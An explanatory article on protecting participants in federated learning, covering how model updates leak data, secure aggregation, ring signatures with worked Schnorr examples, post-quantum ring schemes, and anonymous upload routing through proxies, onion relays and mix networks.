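# Ring signatures and anonymous uploads in federated learning

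## Why hide who sent a model update, and why check that the sender is genuine

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or inside many separate organisations. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method and introduced its standard rule for combining updates in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Phone keyboards were an early use at Google.

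In federated learning, raw data stays on the participant's device, but the model update can reveal both that data and who sent the update. Two tools used together can protect the sender's identity. Anonymous routing hides which device sent the update, and a ring signature proves that the sender is on a list of registered participants without revealing which one.

### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current parameters, the numbers that define the model. Each chosen participant takes a small batch of its own examples, computes the gradient (for each parameter, how fast the model's error grows as that parameter grows) and moves every parameter a small step the other way. It repeats this over its whole dataset, often several times, and sends back the parameters it ends up with. The server then takes a weighted average,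 a rule that McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the parameters the K participants in the round sent, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of examples they trained on, and n is the total number of examples.

In a simple example, three clinics train a model with a single parameter, currently 0.50. Clinic A trains on 100 records and arrives at 0.40, clinic B on 300 records and arrives at 0.60, and clinic C on 600 records and arrives at 0.70. The new value, weighted by each clinic's share of the records, is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.64. A plain average would have given 0.57, because it weights every clinic equally. Real training repeats this calculation for every parameter, and even a small image classifier that McMahan and colleagues tested has 1,663,370 parameters.

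Some systems send gradients instead of parameters. This makes little difference to privacy, because the server knows the parameters it handed out and can subtract them from the ones it gets back to see how much each participant changed the model.

### What an upload gives away

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google runs on Android phones. A phone checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server chooses a few hundred phones from perhaps tens of thousands, and these stay connected until the round ends. Encryption protects the traffic from outsiders but not from the server. In an ordinary upload with a login, the server receives the content of the update, the sender's account or key, the network address and the time. Even the time carries information about the sender. McMahan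 and colleagues noted that American English speakers are likely to plug in their phones at different hours from British English speakers.

The most serious leak can come from the content of the update. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a simple text model with one input per word, the non-zero gradients show exactly which words the user typed. Numerical records can leak just as directly. If the first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias, then for a neuron that a record activates, each weight's gradient equals the bias gradient times the matching input. If the record is (age 61, 2 admissions, blood pressure 140) and the bias gradient is 0.05, the weight gradients are 3.05, 0.10 and 7.00. Anyone who holds the update can divide these by 0.05 to recover the record.

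When a participant trains on many records at once, the division yields only a weighted mixture of them. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest server can undo the mixing. The server tampers with the model it sends out so that neighbouring neurons respond to almost the same records. The difference between their gradients then comes from a small subset of the records, and the attacker uses an algebraic test to check when that subset is small enough to decode exactly. On US census income data, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of one participant in 11 rounds. The participant was training a small fully connected network and took one step per round over its full dataset, which suits the attack.

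The risk is lower when the server follows the protocol and only inspects the updates it receives, at least for images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the usual attack, which starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until it would produce the gradient the server saw. They judged reconstruction improbable with modern, performance-tuned image models, even when an update came from a single image. Their study did not cover servers that tamper with the model, attackers who already know what the data tends to look like, or tables of records.

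Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient information, and the providers did not extend the project. The European Union (2025), in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, says that reconstruction is difficult and works for only a fraction of the training data, but warns against assuming that updates are anonymous.

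### Hiding the content is different from hiding the sender

The best-known remedy for leaking content is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. FedAvg can work with this protocol. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out that the server needs only the total number of examples and the total of the updates, so with a text model the server would learn that one or more users wrote a certain word, but not which users.

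*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) outlines a method in which every pair of participants agrees on random masks that add up to zero. In the example above, each clinic multiplies its parameter by its number of records, which gives 40, 180 and 420. A and B agree on the mask 3,110, A and C on 950, and B and C on 6,400. The first clinic in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 10,000. A then sends 4,100, B sends 3,470 and C sends 3,070, and none of these numbers alone reveals a clinic's original value. Their sum is 10,640, which wraps to 640. Dividing by the total of 1,000 records gives 0.64 again.

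The server still knows that A, B and C took part, and that alone can be sensitive. *AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2025) gives the example of fitness trackers, which scientists have used to monitor sleep in patients with neurocognitive disorders. A watch that uploads to such a study reveals its owner's probable diagnosis, however well the masks hide the numbers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise treats the presence of someone's record in a rare-disease study as private. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi also note that stronger versions of secure aggregation require participants to identify themselves fully, because otherwise outsiders could join.

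How well a system hides a sender depends on the anonymity set, which is the group of participants who could, as far as an observer can tell, have sent a given update. With 1,000 registered patients and no other clue, a guess is right one time in 1,000. If the observer also knows that only four of them were online when the update was sent, a guess is right one time in four. Unlinkability is a stronger property, which also requires that the observer can't link two updates to the same sender. A permanent pseudonym doesn't provide it, because all of a sender's updates carry the same name, and anyone who identifies the sender of one update can then attribute the rest.

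Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi formalize this as a game. The attacker controls the server and may control all but two of the participants. It names two honest participants, one of them trains, and the attacker must guess which one. A system passes if the attacker does at most negligibly better than a coin toss.

McMahan and colleagues observed in 2016 that a server can average updates without knowing where they came from, so participants could send theirs through an anonymity network such as Tor. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) based a design for phones and cars on this idea in *A Practical Cross-Device Federated Learning Framework over 5G Networks*. Participants upload readable parameters over an anonymous network. This avoids masks, which need several exchanges between devices that may drop out halfway, and encrypted arithmetic, which can take millions of operations when each parameter is encrypted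 separately. Yang and colleagues argue that a server cannot infer anything private from parameters if it cannot tell whose they are.

Hiding an update's network route is useful because it removes the easiest clue to the sender, but the update's content is still visible and may identify them. A record recovered by division may point to its owner even without the network address. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) matched unprotected updates to their senders with near-perfect accuracy.

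### Who might send a fake update

A server that accepts uploads from unidentified senders is also vulnerable to false updates that distort the average. If clinic A sends 10.0 instead of 0.40, the average rises from 0.64 to 1.60. If A also claims to hold 9,100 records instead of 100, the average rises to 9.16.

Poisoning means submitting updates, or training on data, chosen to damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. An attacker can train honestly on false examples or alter the update directly. NIST separates attacks that make the model worse at everything, which usually require control of a large share of the participants, from targeted attacks, which change its answers in a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger. According to NIST, most backdoors fade unless the compromised participants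 keep taking part, so an attacker who wants one to last has reason to return in later rounds.

Fake updates can come from four kinds of sender, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

The impostor is an outsider without a registered key who poses as a participant. Yang and colleagues added ring signatures to their design with this attacker in mind. They assumed that registered cars might be curious about one another but would not submit fake parameters.

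In their survey *IoT Authentication in Federated Learning*, Badhib, Alshehri and Cherif (2025) describe session hijacking, in which an attacker steals credentials from a live connection between a participant and the server, then uses them to send fake updates as that participant.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers or invents many identities. If the server includes each identity's update in the average, an attacker with fifty accounts counts as fifty participants.

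A dishonest member who registered properly signs with a valid key, which is why Badhib and colleagues call such participants hard to detect. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026), a recent design for anonymous participation, assumes that any number of participants may be malicious and hold valid credentials. Its guarantees do not cover Sybil registration or the voluntary sharing of credentials, so whoever runs registration has to deal with those.

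### Keys, hashes and signatures

The usual way to check a sender is a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The private key is a secret random number, and the public key is a value easily computed from it that anyone may see. Working out the private key from the public one would take longer than any attacker has. At registration, the server records each participant's public key.

Signatures also rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. Changing one digit of the input yields an unrelated digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. The classifier with 1,663,370 parameters takes up about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and the widely used SHA-256 reduces it to 32 bytes. A signature tied to the digest therefore covers the entire update.

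A scheme that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr presented in 1989 shows how the parts fit together. Everyone agrees on a base g and a large prime, and takes remainders on division by that prime. The signer's private key is x and the public key is X = g^x. To sign, the signer picks a fresh random number k and computes R = g^k. It then hashes R together with the message to get a number c, the challenge, and computes s = k + c·x. The signature is the pair (R, s). The server recomputes c and accepts if

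g^s = R · X^c

As a small example, let the prime be 23 and g = 2. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the exponents wrap around at 11. A private key of 7 gives the public key X = 13. With k = 5, R is 9. If the hash gives c = 3, then s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which wraps to 4. The server calculates 2⁴ = 16 on the left and 9 × 13³ on the right, which also leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23.

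Someone who does not know x could choose s and c first, then compute an R that satisfies the equation. But the hash of that R and the message must also equal c, which practically never happens with numbers of realistic size. Participants also sign the round number with the update, since otherwise anyone who recorded an old upload could send it again.

To check an ordinary signature, the server must put the sender's public key X into the equation, and its register lists whose key that is. The check therefore identifies the sender. Sending the update through an anonymity network hides the sender's address, but the signature inside the upload still reveals who sent it. Leaving the signature off restores anonymity, but the server then can't tell a genuine sender from an impostor.

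At Google, Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they could not authenticate users by identity. They relied instead on a check built into Android that the device and the app are genuine. The check gives some protection against tampered phones, but it does not stop people from manipulating a model with untampered ones. It also does not show that a phone belongs in a particular patient study.

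The organisers could hide who sent an update by giving all participants the same private key, so that every signature looks alike. But if that key leaked, anyone could use it, and nobody could cancel one participant's access without replacing the key for all. The organisers could instead register participants under invented names, but Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi object that in existing systems of this kind the server or a trusted third party knows who is behind each name. A ring signature avoids both problems. The equation used to check it includes a list of public keys, and it holds if the signer knows the private key to any one of them.

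## How a ring signature is made and checked

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) named ring signatures and first defined them formally. In its example, Bob, a cabinet member, wants to leak a story about the prime minister to a journalist. An ordinary signature would identify him, but without any signature the journalist could not tell that the story came from the cabinet. Bob therefore makes a ring signature that lists the public keys of all the cabinet members, including his own, and sends the signed message through an anonymizing service. A participant in federated learning can sign and send an update in the same way.

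The listed keys form the ring. To sign, Bob needs his own private key and the other members' public keys. He does not need the other members' consent, and they may never learn that he used their keys. Rivest and colleagues chose the word "ring" because their scheme has no manager, just as a ring has no centre.

### The first construction

The 2001 scheme uses RSA, an older kind of key pair. An RSA public key defines a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the holder of the private key can run backwards. The signature contains a value x for each member, and anyone can put it through that member's function to get a value y. For a ring of three, the signature is valid if

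E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

Here v is a random starting value, ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ, and E is a cipher whose key is the hash of the message. The chain starts and ends at v, which closes it into a ring.

Suppose member 2 is signing. She picks v, x₁ and x₃ at random and computes y₁ and y₃. Only one value of y₂ now satisfies the equation, and she finds it by working forwards from the v inside the brackets and backwards from the v on the right. She then uses her private key to turn y₂ into x₂, which is the only step an outsider can't do.

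Rivest and colleagues first tried joining the y values with ⊕ and no cipher. In a large enough ring, an attacker could forge a signature for that version without any private key, by picking two random x values for each member and using linear algebra to choose one from each pair so that the y values combined to the required value.

### A ring of Schnorr signatures

Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki, in *1-out-of-n Signatures from a Variety of Keys* (2002), built a ring from Schnorr keys, the kind in the earlier example. An ordinary Schnorr signature involves one challenge c and one response s. In the ring version every member has both, and each member's challenge comes from hashing the message with the previous member's R:

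c(i+1) = H(m, g^s(i) · y(i)^c(i))

Here m is the message and y(i) is member i's public key. After the last member, the chain returns to the first. The response is s = k − x·c, where x is the private key. The sign differs from the earlier example, but the arithmetic still works because g^s · y^c = g^(k − xc) · g^(xc) = g^k.

Anyone who already knows a member's challenge can pick that member's response at random and calculate R from the two, without a private key. The signer does this for every other ring member. For her own position, she has to set R = g^k before she knows her challenge. When the chain returns to her, R and the challenge are both fixed, and only someone with her private key can compute the response that fits them.

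The numbers from the Schnorr example will do for a ring of three. The prime is 23, g is 2 and exponents wrap around at 11. The private keys are 3, 5 and 7, which give the public keys 8, 9 and 13. The message is m = 4, and the hash H(m, R) is just m + R with the remainder taken on division by 11. Member 2 signs as follows:

1. She picks k = 4 and computes 2⁴ = 16. Member 3's challenge is 4 + 16 = 20, which wraps to c₃ = 9.
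2. She picks s₃ = 2 for member 3 and computes 2² × 13⁹, which leaves a remainder of 12. Member 1's challenge is 4 + 12 = 16, which wraps to c₁ = 5.
3. She picks s₁ = 1 for member 1 and computes 2¹ × 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 9. Her own challenge is 4 + 9 = 13, which wraps to c₂ = 2.
4. She closes the loop with her private key: s₂ = 4 − 5 × 2 = −6, which wraps to 5.

The signature is c₁ = 5 and s = (1, 5, 2). To check it, the server starts from c₁ and goes round once, treating every member alike:

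| Member | Challenge | Response | R = g^s · y^c, modulo 23 | Next challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2¹ × 8⁵ → 9 | 4 + 9 → 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2⁵ × 9² → 16 | 4 + 16 → 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 2² × 13⁹ → 12 | 4 + 12 → 5 |

The last challenge equals the first, so the server accepts the signature.

Numbers this small give no security. Anyone can find a private key by trying 11 exponents, and an outsider who picks the starting challenge and all three responses at random will close the loop one time in 11. Real schemes use a proper hash function and numbers of about 256 bits, which are large enough to make both attacks infeasible. Abe and colleagues also include the list of public keys in every hash, so that nobody can add a key to a finished signature or remove one. Their method can mix RSA and Schnorr keys in one ring, which could help hospitals that already hold different kinds of key.

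### Signing a whole update

In federated learning, m is the digest of the update. The participant hashes the whole file once and uses the 32-byte result at every step of the ring. Otherwise, signing the 6.7-megabyte classifier from the earlier example in a ring of 1,024 would mean hashing the file 1,024 times, for a total of about 6.8 gigabytes.

Changing any parameter changes the digest, so the loop no longer closes. In the small example, if someone changes m from 4 to 5 after member 2 has signed, the server goes round the ring and arrives at 9 instead of 5.

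The signature protects only what goes into the digest, so the participant should include the number of training examples as well as the round number. If clinic A left out its number of training examples, someone who intercepted the upload could change it from 100 to 9,100 and the signature would still be valid.

### What counts as a forgery

Bender, Katz and Morselli argued in *Ring Signatures* (2005) that most earlier security definitions ignored realistic attacks, and they proposed stricter ones. They define unforgeability as a game. The attacker sees the public keys of all the honest members and can ask any of them to sign any message with any ring, even a ring that includes keys the attacker made. It can also take over members and learn their private keys. To win, the attacker must produce a valid signature for a combination of message and ring that no honest member has signed, and the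 ring must contain only honest members whose keys it has not taken. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

The condition on the ring is needed because anyone who holds one of the listed keys can sign. If a dishonest member signs a poisoned update with a valid key, the signature is not a forgery.

Weaker definitions let the attacker see signatures from only one fixed ring. Bender and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that met this weaker standard but failed when the attacker could also request signatures for smaller rings. Later work repaired the flaw. The stricter standard is the relevant one for federated learning because the list of participants changes as people join and leave.

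For the Schnorr ring, Abe and colleagues proved that a successful forger could be used to compute private keys from public ones. A forger has to calculate the hashes in some order, and since the chain is a loop, there must be a member whose R the forger fixed before learning that member's challenge. The proof runs the forger again from that point with a different challenge. This produces two responses, s and s′, to two challenges, c and c′, for the same R, and the private key follows:

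x = (s − s′) / (c′ − c)

In the small example, member 2 answered challenge 2 with response 5. With the same k, the response to challenge 9 would have been 3. The formula gives (5 − 3) / (9 − 2) = 2/7, which is 5 modulo 11, her private key. Forging is therefore hard as long as computing private keys is hard. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, a common simplification in cryptography. A signer must never use k twice, because the same formula could then be used to compute her private key.

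### What happens when private keys leak

Bender and colleagues define anonymity with a guessing game much like the one Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi use. Here the attacker names a message, a ring and two of the ring's honest members, and has to guess which of the two signed. As in the unforgeability game, the ring may contain keys the attacker made.

A server can store signed updates for years and might later obtain participants' keys from stolen phones or old backups. Bender and colleagues define two stronger versions of the game that account for leaked keys. In the first, the attacker also receives the secrets of everyone except one of the two candidates. This covers attacks where the other members of a ring cooperate to prove that a particular person signed. In the second, called full key exposure, the attacker receives everyone's secrets, including the signer's. In both versions, these secrets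 include the random numbers that the members used to generate their keys.

Some schemes, including the first construction that Bender and colleagues describe, fail this last test. In that construction, the signer makes an ordinary signature, encrypts it under the public keys of the whole ring and proves that one of several encrypted values contains a valid signature. Someone who obtains all the random numbers used to generate the keys can decrypt these values and see who signed. Bender and colleagues fix this by having members generate their encryption keys without ever producing the matching decryption keys.

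The Schnorr ring passes the test because every member is equally likely to produce a given signature. Suppose the server has learned all three private keys and receives the signature c₁ = 5, s = (1, 5, 2). It can use k = s + x·c to calculate the k each member would have needed. Member 1 would have needed 1 + 3 × 5 = 16, which wraps to 5. Member 2 would have needed 4 and member 3 would have needed 10, and all three values are possible. A signer chooses k and two responses at random, each from 11 options. Whichever member signs, exactly one of the 1,331 combinations produces this signature. Each member therefore has a 1 in 1,331 chance of producing it, so the server can't tell from the signature who signed.

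This is why cryptographers call the anonymity unconditional. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not identify the signer, and the argument does not depend on the quality of the hash function. Unforgeability can't be unconditional, because such an attacker could work out a member's private key from the matching public key and then sign as that member.

The guarantee depends on the signer's random numbers. Rivest and colleagues describe a signer who generates the other members' values from a short secret seed so that he can later prove he signed by publishing the seed. Phones also normally generate random numbers from a seed. If a phone kept the seed it used for an upload and someone else found it, that person could prove that the phone had signed.

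These definitions also imply unlinkability, even between signatures with different rings, so the server cannot tell whether ten signed updates came from ten members or from one member who signed ten times. Linkable ring signatures reveal such repeats, and accountable ring signatures let a designated party identify the signer.

### Choosing the ring

A ring signature hides the signer among the listed keys, but the anonymity set can be much smaller than the ring. Bender and colleagues note that an attacker who owns every key except the signer's can identify the signer, because the attacker knows it did not sign. Similarly, in a ring of three, members 1 and 3 can conclude that member 2 signed if they tell each other that they did not. If a server gives out a ring of 100 keys and secretly made 97 of them, the anonymity set is three.

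Keys of phones that the server did not invite to the round do not help either, and they make the signature slower to check.

A dishonest server could also send each participant a slightly different list of keys. The list is part of what the participant signs, so the server could identify the sender from the list that came back. Participants can prevent this by checking that they all have the same list, for example by comparing its digest with one published somewhere the server can't alter it.

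Letting participants choose their own rings can also reveal who sent an update. Suppose each participant in a study of 1,000 picks nine others at random for every upload, and the server works out from the content that two updates came from the same person. There is about a 92% chance that the sender's key is the only one in both rings. If everyone in a round uses the same ring, the server can't narrow down the sender by comparing rings from that round.

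### How size and time grow with the ring

A Schnorr ring signature contains the starting challenge and one response for each member, so its size grows in proportion to the ring. *Privacy-preserving Signatures* (Chator, Green and Tiwari, 2025) surveys this scheme and many others, and gives formulas for the size of each signature and the computation needed to check it. One of these schemes, DualRing (2021), compresses the per-member values into a short proof, so its signatures grow only with the logarithm of the ring size. The table applies the formulas to four ring sizes. It measures checking in exponentiations (raising a number to a large power), which take up most of the time. The signature sizes exclude the list of public keys, which the server already has.

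| Members | Schnorr ring, size | Schnorr ring, checking | DualRing, size | DualRing, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288 bytes | 10 | 320 bytes | 15 |
| 32 | 1,056 bytes | 40 | 448 bytes | 43 |
| 1,024 | 32,800 bytes | 1,280 | 768 bytes | 1,045 |
| 1,048,576 | 33.6 megabytes | 1.3 million | 1,408 bytes | 1.0 million |

Doubling the ring adds only 64 bytes to a DualRing signature, but a plain Schnorr ring signature is smaller for rings of fewer than about ten members. With 1,024 members, the Schnorr ring signature adds only about half a percent to a 6.7-megabyte update. With a million members, it would be five times as large as the update.

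Checking time is a bigger obstacle than signature length. DualRing shortens the signature, but checking it still takes about one exponentiation per member. Chator and colleagues call such linear checking times a continuing obstacle, even for schemes with short signatures. They timed an implementation of a ring signature from the cryptocurrency Monero on a computer with an Apple M1 Pro chip. Checking one signature took 6.4 milliseconds with 32 members, 204 milliseconds with 1,024, 6.6 seconds with 32,768 and just over three minutes with about a million. Signing took almost exactly as long. At these speeds, a server that receives 300 updates in a round would take about a minute to check them with a ring of 1,024 and about 33 minutes with a ring of 32,768, unless it spread the work over several processors.

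A server can avoid much of this work when everyone uses the same ring. Some schemes condense the list of keys into one short value, called an accumulator, and each signer proves that their key is in it. Chator and colleagues list one such design from 2004, in which a signature is 4,800 bytes and checking it takes about 21 RSA operations, whatever the ring's size.

Group signatures also stay the same size as the group grows, and two that Chator and colleagues tested took under 4 milliseconds to check with about a million members. Group signatures rely on a manager who sets up the group and can identify any signer, whereas a basic ring signature gives nobody that power.

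### Ring signatures that should survive quantum computers

Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could compute private keys from the public keys in RSA and Schnorr schemes and then sign as any participant, so a new signature would no longer prove that the signer belongs to the ring. Old updates signed with the Schnorr ring would remain anonymous, because the private keys do not reveal who signed.

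*PLATRS* (2026), a design for blockchains, describes lattice problems as a main replacement. In a typical lattice scheme, the private key is a list of small numbers s, and the public key is t = A·s, where A is a public grid of random numbers. Routine algebra can find a list that satisfies the equation, but finding one whose entries are all small is very hard, and researchers know of no efficient quantum method for it.

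Lattice schemes can use the same loop as the Schnorr ring. *Obscura-PQ* (2026), a privacy protocol for the Algorand blockchain, passes a chain of challenges round the ring like this, but allows at most ten members. Responses need more care in lattice schemes, because they have to be small and their exact size could reveal something about the private key. The signer adds random noise to hide the key. In many schemes, the signer also discards some responses and tries again, so that the ones kept have the same distribution whatever the key is.

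For large rings, *SMILE* (Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Seiler, 2021) has the signer prove that they know the private key for a hidden position in the list. The signer writes the position in base 32. In a ring of 1,024, for example, position 700 has the digits 21 and 28, because 21 × 32 + 28 = 700. The signer represents each digit by a row of 32 entries, all 0 except for a single 1, and hides these rows in a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The proof uses the first digit to reduce the problem to a list 32 times shorter, then repeats the step with the next digit. Making the ring 32 times larger therefore adds only one more digit.

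A SMILE signature takes up 16 kilobytes for a ring of 32 members and 22 kilobytes for a ring of 33.5 million. Raptor is an older lattice scheme whose signatures grow in direct proportion to the size of the ring, from 10 kilobytes for 8 members to 81 kilobytes for 64 and 5,161 kilobytes for 4,096.

Other schemes produce smaller signatures for small and medium rings. Gandalf, a 2024 lattice scheme for very small rings, uses 1,236 bytes for two members and about 600 more for each additional member. Chator and colleagues give a formula for the signature size of the lattice version of DualRing, which is about 4.5 kilobytes plus 26 bytes per member, or 5.4 kilobytes for 32 members and 31 kilobytes for 1,024. Gandalf signatures are the smallest of these for up to seven members, lattice DualRing signatures from there to nearly 500, and SMILE signatures beyond that. All of them are small compared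 with an update of several megabytes.

*ChipmunkRing* (2025) reports signatures of 20.5 kilobytes for two members and 279.7 kilobytes for 64, which it describes as three to five times smaller than those of earlier lattice schemes. Its comparison leaves out SMILE and Gandalf, whose signatures are much smaller. The scheme's advantage is speed. Signing takes 1.1 to 15.1 milliseconds and checking takes 0.4 to 4.5.

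A signature scheme based on a problem that is hard for quantum computers still needs a proof that it is safe from them. The usual proofs assume that the attacker computes one hash at a time, but a quantum computer can evaluate a hash function on many inputs in superposition. Beckmann and Majenz (2026), in *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures*, gave the first proofs that account for this in Gandalf and in rings built like the one by Abe and colleagues. For rings like Abe's, their general guarantee weakens exponentially as members join. It is meaningful for two members, the size that private messaging needs, but gives little assurance for a ring of several hundred participants. This is a limit of the proof, and Beckmann and Majenz do not expect it to reflect the schemes' true strength. They also prove a much better guarantee, practical for larger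 rings, for schemes in which the signer commits to several hidden values and opens only those the challenge selects.

Another approach avoids assuming that the hash function is perfectly random. *Compact Lattice-Based NIZK Arguments for Set Membership and Ring Signatures without RO* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with lattice signatures whose size grows only with the logarithm of the ring size. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would gain at most a negligible advantage in guessing the signer. In exchange, all participants must trust that someone generated a shared string of public data correctly in advance.

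## Hiding the network route of an upload

Suppose a medical study has 1,024 registered patients, and one of them signs her update with a ring signature that lists all 1,024 keys. From the signature alone, the server has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing who she is. But her phone sends the update over the internet, and the connection shows the server the phone's network address. If the phone registered from that address, or downloaded the model from it that morning, the server can look up whose it is, which shrinks the anonymity set from 1,024 patients to one.

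*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) warns that a server can also use addresses and timestamps to link separate updates to one person. If a home connection keeps the same address for a month, the server can link thirty daily updates, even if it cannot yet identify the household.

Participants can hide where their updates come from by sending them through other computers. How well this works depends on what each computer's operator can learn and which operators would have to cooperate to identify a sender.

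### One proxy

A proxy is a computer that passes on messages under its own address. The phone encrypts its update and ring signature so that only the server can read them, then sends them to the proxy. The proxy can see the phone's address and the time and size of the upload, but not its contents. The server decrypts the upload and checks the signature, but sees only the proxy's address.

Neither the proxy nor the server can connect the patient to her update on its own, but together they can do it easily. If the proxy's records show that her phone sent a package at 9:14:07, and the server's records show which update arrived from the proxy a moment later, the ring signature no longer hides which update is hers.

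### Three onion relays

Onion routing divides the proxy's knowledge among several relays. The phone picks three and wraps the update in one layer of encryption for each, on top of the layer for the server:

E₁(relay 2, E₂(relay 3, E₃(server, E_S(update, ring signature))))

Only relay 1 can remove the layer E₁. Inside, it finds the address of relay 2 and another package that it can't read. Relays 2 and 3 each do the same with their own layer.

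| Party | Gets the package from | Sends it to | Can read the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay 1 | The phone | Relay 2 | No |
| Relay 2 | Relay 1 | Relay 3 | No |
| Relay 3 | Relay 2 | The server | No |
| Server | Relay 3 | – | Yes |

If the server and relay 3 compare records, they learn only that the update came from relay 2. The weak point is timing. Tor, the best-known onion network, passes data on without batching or deliberately delaying it, because people use it to browse the web. Hunkeler and Spitz (2025) explain in *Peer-Based Mixing for Decentralized Federated Learning* that an observer who can watch both ends of a path through such a network can work out who is communicating.

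In federated learning, the server already observes one end of the route. To trace an upload, it only needs help from someone who can observe the other end, such as the phone's internet provider or the operator of relay 1. If 300 phones upload over ten minutes, a new upload starts every two seconds on average. If the relays add a few tenths of a second, usually only one phone started at the right moment to match a given arrival. Upload size also helps match them when participants send files of different lengths.

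### A mix network

David Chaum proposed mix networks in 1981 to defeat this kind of traffic analysis. Like an onion relay, a mix removes a layer of encryption from each packet, but it also collects packets into a batch, shuffles them and sends them out together. All packets have the same length, and removing a layer changes every byte, so an observer cannot match incoming and outgoing packets by their appearance.

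Suppose the phone's packet enters the first of three mixes along with 99 packets from other phones. The first mix can link the phone's address to its outgoing packet. Someone watching that mix's connections sees 100 packets go in and 100 different ones come out, so they have a 1 in 100 chance of following the right one. The second mix can see only the mixes on either side of it. The third can see that the packet came from the second mix and is going to the server. The server reads the update but can identify only the mix that delivered it. As long as one of the three mixes is honest and has a full batch, the other two can't match their records by time as the relays could.

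Batching adds delay. If one packet arrives every two seconds, a batch of 100 takes more than three minutes to fill. That is too slow for browsing, but Hunkeler and Spitz argue that federated learning can tolerate the delay better.

A batch must also contain packets from many senders to protect any one of them. Model updates are large, so one phone can fill several batches by itself. The 6.7-megabyte classifier from the earlier example makes about 650 packets of 10 kilobytes each, enough to fill six batches of 100. An attacker can fill most of a batch on purpose. In what Hunkeler and Spitz call an N–1 attack, the attacker sends 99 of the 100 packets, recognises them when they come out, and follows the remaining one.

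### Federated learning through a proxy

*Secured cost-effective anonymous federated learning with proxied privacy enhancement for personal devices* (Brennaf, Yang and Lanfranchi, 2025) presents two designs with a single proxy.

In the first, called two-stage communication, the server chooses the participants for a round and sends them the model and a public key directly. Each participant trains the model, encrypts the update with that key and sends it through a proxy of their choice. The server knows who is in the round but not who sent which update. A dishonest server could choose one real participant and fill the other places with fakes, which has the same effect as filling a ring with keys it made itself.

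The second design, three-stage communication, also hides who participates. The server offers a public key to everyone eligible. A volunteer creates a fresh key pair and sends the public half to the server through a proxy. The server encrypts the model with that key and returns it the same way, together with a new key for the update. The volunteer trains the model and uploads the update, again through a proxy. Because volunteers never contact the server directly, it does not learn which of the eligible people took part.

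A server could still trace participants by giving each one a different encryption key or upload address and noting which one each upload uses. Participants can check for this by comparing keys, just as they should compare the lists of public keys in their rings. A proxy that carries both the keys and the update can substitute its own key and read everything. A ring signature would prevent it from altering the update, but not from reading it.

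The most serious risk is that the proxy and the server cooperate. Brennaf and colleagues mention that a server might offer a bounty for names. They advise participants to choose reliable or private proxies and suggest using a different one for each message. But using more proxies raises the chance of picking one that works with the server. If one proxy in ten does, someone who picks at random for each of 20 uploads has an 88% chance of being exposed at least once. Someone who stays with one proxy has a 10% chance, but if that proxy works with the server, the server can identify every upload.

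In a test with 12 participants and two proxies on the internet, training took 26% to 32% longer than on a local network. Encryption itself slowed training on a CPU by only a few percent, but traffic rose from 236 megabytes to between 472 and 558. Much of that increase probably came from how the browser software encoded the encrypted data, since modern encryption adds very little to a file's length. Compression brought traffic back to about the original level, but in a larger test it made training two to four times slower. The experiments measured speed, traffic and memory, but not how often an attacker could identify a sender.

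Brennaf and colleagues could not use RSA, partly because one RSA operation with their settings encrypts at most 190 bytes and an update was 1.88 megabytes. Mix networks commonly avoid this size limit with hybrid encryption, in which the sender encrypts the file with a fresh random key and then encrypts only that key with the slower public-key method.

### Onion routing on participants' devices

Participants could use the existing Tor network, but the 2020 survey questions whether third-party networks could carry the load if federated learning used them widely. Small devices also struggle with Tor's cryptography, and a malicious relay can attract traffic by overstating its speed.

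*FedTor* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems for networks of small connected devices. It replaces Tor's key agreement method with one that uses fewer resources, and it rates relays by comparing the speed each relay reports with the speed that others observe. A relay that reports 100 megabits per second but delivers 10 gets a poor rating, and participants avoid it. In simulations, this reduced the share of malicious relays that participants used. According to Hunkeler and Spitz, participants in FedTor also serve as relays, and a separate server stores the ratings and supplies them when a participant chooses a path.

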